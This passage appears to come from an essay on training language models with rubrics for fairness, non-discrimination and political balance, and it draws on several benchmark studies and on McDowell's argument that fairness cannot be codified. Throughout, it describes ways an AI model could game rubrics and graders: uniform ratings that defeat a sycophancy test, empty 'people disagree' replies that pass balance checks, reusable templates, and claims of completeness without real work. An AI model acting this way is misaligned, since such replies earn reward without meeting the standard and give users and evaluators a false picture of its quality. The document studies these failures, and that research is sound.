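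One criterion concerns discrimination. A single reply rarely reveals discrimination, so the judge compares the reply with new replies to the same prompt with the demographic details removed. To test the criterion, the researchers had models recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, changing only the person's name and pronouns. They also deliberately corrupted the preference data by switching a growing share of the preferences towards the stereotype.

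Models trained with a conventional reward model learned the stereotype and carried it over to film recommendations. Models trained with the rubric changed little, no matter how much bias the researchers added. Gaebler and colleagues explain that the discrimination criterion measures whether a model treats men and women differently, but not which group benefits, so weighting that criterion can penalize unequal treatment but can't directly favour stereotypes.

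This is good evidence that general criteria can keep one kind of bias out of training, but it isn't much evidence about judgement. A model that ignores the person's name matches the stereotype half the time, but so would a model that picked jobs at random. The criterion also has the same weight for every prompt. Removing the religious detail from the hijab question changes the correct answer, and a judge could mistake that change for discrimination. The instructions are to preserve whatever is relevant to the task, but someone still has to decide when religion is relevant.

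The sycophancy test has the same gap. Models rated a text from 1 to 5 after the user said they liked or disliked it. A penalty on sycophancy made the two ratings more alike, but a model that gave every text a 3 would have scored perfectly.

For political questions, Gaebler and colleagues score liberal and conservative arguments on separate criteria to distinguish a reply that develops both positions from one that develops neither. A single criterion for balance would miss that difference. But when they shift a model's politics, they raise the weight of one criterion and lower the other by the same amount. This doesn't change how a reply that argues both sides equally well scores relative to one that argues neither. They test whether liberals or conservatives would like the reply more, so an empty reply would probably be rated neutral.

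Gaebler and colleagues didn't measure repeated wording, layout or tactics. They also trained their models on fixed pools of candidates, so training couldn't produce new tricks. They say it remains open whether stronger optimization would lead to reward hacking.

### Models that overlook differences that matter

A specific rubric for the hijab prompt helps only if its writer notices that the religious practice matters. The writer is usually a language model, and Wang and colleagues found that models often missed such differences. They tested ten models from late 2024, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Claude, so newer models may do better.

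The eight tests contain 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the other half. Four tests concern facts, such as US discrimination law or which groups are overrepresented in a job. The other four depend on stated values, such as the view that an assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype.

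Let $A$ be the number of questions on which a model correctly distinguishes between the groups, out of the $N$ that call for it. Let $F$ be the number on which it distinguishes between them but should have treated them alike. The two scores are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{N}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+F}$$

A model that always answered "treat both alike" would get half the questions right, but its DiffAware score would be 0. A model that always distinguished between groups, and chose correctly whenever the groups should be treated differently, would score 1 on DiffAware but only 0.5 on CtxtAware. A fixed policy of either kind therefore scores poorly on at least one measure. But the model only picks an option, so the test can't show whether its explanations would follow a template.

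Older fairness benchmarks are much easier to pass by formula. Of the 37 that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault, so a model could pass them by treating every group the same. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores.

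The researchers also added instructions to be unbiased to the prompts. These instructions resemble a general criterion, and they lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, especially on the questions about values. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither sex was. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences could raise DiffAware, but they lowered CtxtAware. As in relocation, one indiscriminate habit was partly replaced by its opposite. Training models on the same standards might have different effects from adding them to a prompt.

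A rubric writer with the same blind spot might require "the same answer for both employees" in the hijab case. Training would then reward the wrong reply, even if the judge applied the rubric perfectly.

### Could an empty answer pass for political balance?

The law settles the shop owner's question, but many disputes about fairness have no agreed answer. A rubric that requires a verdict on affirmative action builds in its writer's politics. Shan and Shao warn that rubrics can turn cultural or political bias into criteria that people then treat as objective standards, and recommend involving a wider range of people in writing them. A developer who wants to avoid taking sides will probably reward balance, which again risks stock answers.

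OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking grades replies from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
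- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without a good reason

The two GPT-5 models that OpenAI tested scored about 30% lower on bias than its earlier models, GPT-4o and o3. Charged prompts, particularly liberal ones, produced the most bias.

Each of the five criteria describes a fault to avoid. The answer "People hold many sincere views on immigration" avoids the first four and might count as a refusal, which is the fifth, but a bland paragraph for each side would probably avoid all five. OpenAI published only a simplified version of the grader's instructions, and the full version may penalize vagueness. Answers to the five versions of a question should also have similar reasoning and coverage, so some repetition within a topic is desirable. The test doesn't measure repetition across its 100 topics, where reusing the same paragraphs would suggest a template.

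A second test, in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach an issue from opposite sides, such as requests for essays supporting each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the two replies together for even-handedness, which means similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It separately records refusals and whether a reply acknowledges opposing views, partly by looking for statements with "however" and "although".

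A single stock sentence could meet the criterion for opposing views, and the results suggest such sentences are a poor sign of balance. Llama 4 and Grok 4 acknowledged the other side in similar shares of their replies (31% and 34%), but they scored 66% and 96% for even-handedness.

The even-handedness score is harder to earn with an empty reply, although the choice of grader matters. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares graders on a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, while Claude failed these pairs. A fuller template could satisfy both graders, since an essay with three arguments, some evidence and one caveat has the same depth whichever party it supports. The test never compares essays on different topics, such as healthcare and gun control, so it would not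 penalize a model for reusing the template.

Since early 2024, Anthropic has also trained models on general criteria of this kind, rewarding replies that fit a list of character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could tell whether the model is liberal or conservative, and another is discussing different perspectives on controversial topics without taking sides. If the accumulation argument is right, a sentence like "people disagree about this" should earn reward on every political prompt. Anthropic doesn't report how often its models use such sentences, and its test can't isolate the effect of the traits because Claude also had a system prompt with instructions about neutrality.

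Users may like the result. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, which found that people saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt gave many models a more neutral stance that more users trusted. As with templated empathy, an approach that people prefer in a single reply could still be formulaic across thousands of replies.

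### Can anyone write fairness down?

Badly chosen criteria could explain the problem so far. In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) gives a reason to think that no list of criteria could be enough. In his main example, a kind person reliably sees what a situation requires, which takes more than concern for feelings, because sometimes the important fact is that somebody has a right. The shop owner could spare the Christian assistant's feelings by banning the hijab as well, but that would wrong the other assistant. McDowell concludes that nobody can be fully kind without also being fair. If so, an empathy rubric that leaves out fairness will sometimes reward the wrong reply.

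He then argues that rules can't capture this ability. However carefully someone drafts a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. The drafter hasn't necessarily changed their mind, because their understanding may never have been reducible to a formula. For example, "Treat both employees equally" works for the caps but not for the hijab. Adding "except for religious practice" covers the hijab, but the next case may need another exception.

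McDowell argues that people can judge consistently without following a rule, even an unstated one. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, 1008, convinced that this is going on in the same way. The pupil's answers up to 1000 and all the teacher's examples fitted the rule. Most people continue the series correctly because they share a sense of what counts as similar, and even a mathematical rule depends on that shared sense. If arithmetic can be rational on that basis, so can moral judgement without a formula. People learn moral judgement from a few examples and some discussion, then apply it to new cases.

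McDowell also rejects ranking concerns in advance, even with a separate ranking for each type of situation. That view would count against fixed weights, including a scheme with one set of weights for sad users and another for angry ones.

A developer can reply that prompt-specific criteria aren't general rules. The criterion "Says that the hijab and the cap need different answers" applies to one message, and its author wrote it after reading that message. It isn't meant to settle other cases, so the developer could accept McDowell's whole argument and still use the rubric.

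*Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (Furlan, 2024) reviews a similar debate in bioethics. Broad principles such as respect for autonomy give little guidance in particular cases, so some philosophers make them more specific, for example by saying that doctors should respect the autonomy of competent patients by following their advance directives once they become incompetent. Furlan objects that this leads to thousands of principles, and eventually to a separate one for each case. By then, decisions rest on judgement about individual cases, and the theory is based on principles in name only.

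The objection about sheer numbers is weaker for computers, as RubricHub shows. Furlan's other objection is harder to answer. Someone has to decide which principles a case calls for, and if another rule guides that decision, someone has to decide how to apply that rule too. A rubric writer faces the same problem. The message about the hijab mentions a shop, a ban, two religions and two kinds of headwear, and the writer must decide which of these matter. If the writer is a language model following general instructions, those instructions can fail in the same way as general criteria.

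Vaguer criteria also require judgement. *A Particularist but Codifiable Virtue Ethics* argues that virtue ethics can be codified in rules that use virtue terms. A rubric could likewise ask whether a reply is fair to both employees. The judge would then need to understand what fairness requires, whereas the writer of a more specific criterion would already have worked most of that out.

This doesn't mean a model can't learn to be fair. Furlan discusses an argument by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith that moral terms must track some pattern in the facts, or nobody could apply them to new cases. He answers that a pattern can exist even if no finite set of principles captures it. If he is right, a model might still learn the pattern from examples, as McDowell's learner does. The preference-trained generator of empathy rubrics may be a small step in that direction, because it learned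 from people's choices as well as written instructions.

If a policy trained on specific rubrics still gives formulaic answers about fairness, McDowell's view is one possible explanation. The rubric may also have left out something a better writer would have included, or the judge may have given credit too easily. Even if the rubric and judge were both sound, GRPO could favour a reusable frame. Formulaic answers also appear where the standard can clearly be written down, as with the science answers that said they were complete instead of deriving an equation. Varied, well-judged answers would not refute McDowell either, because he could credit them to the good judgement of whoever wrote the rubrics.

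To separate some of these causes, researchers could train one policy on rubrics written by a language model and another on rubrics written by experts, using the same prompts and judge. They could then keep the experts' rubrics and use a more accurate judge. If either change made the answers less formulaic, the original rubric writer or judge was at least partly responsible. If neither did, the training method could still be the cause, or the experts could have missed something that they would add next time. No number of failed rubrics can prove McDowell's claim that no code would ever be enough.
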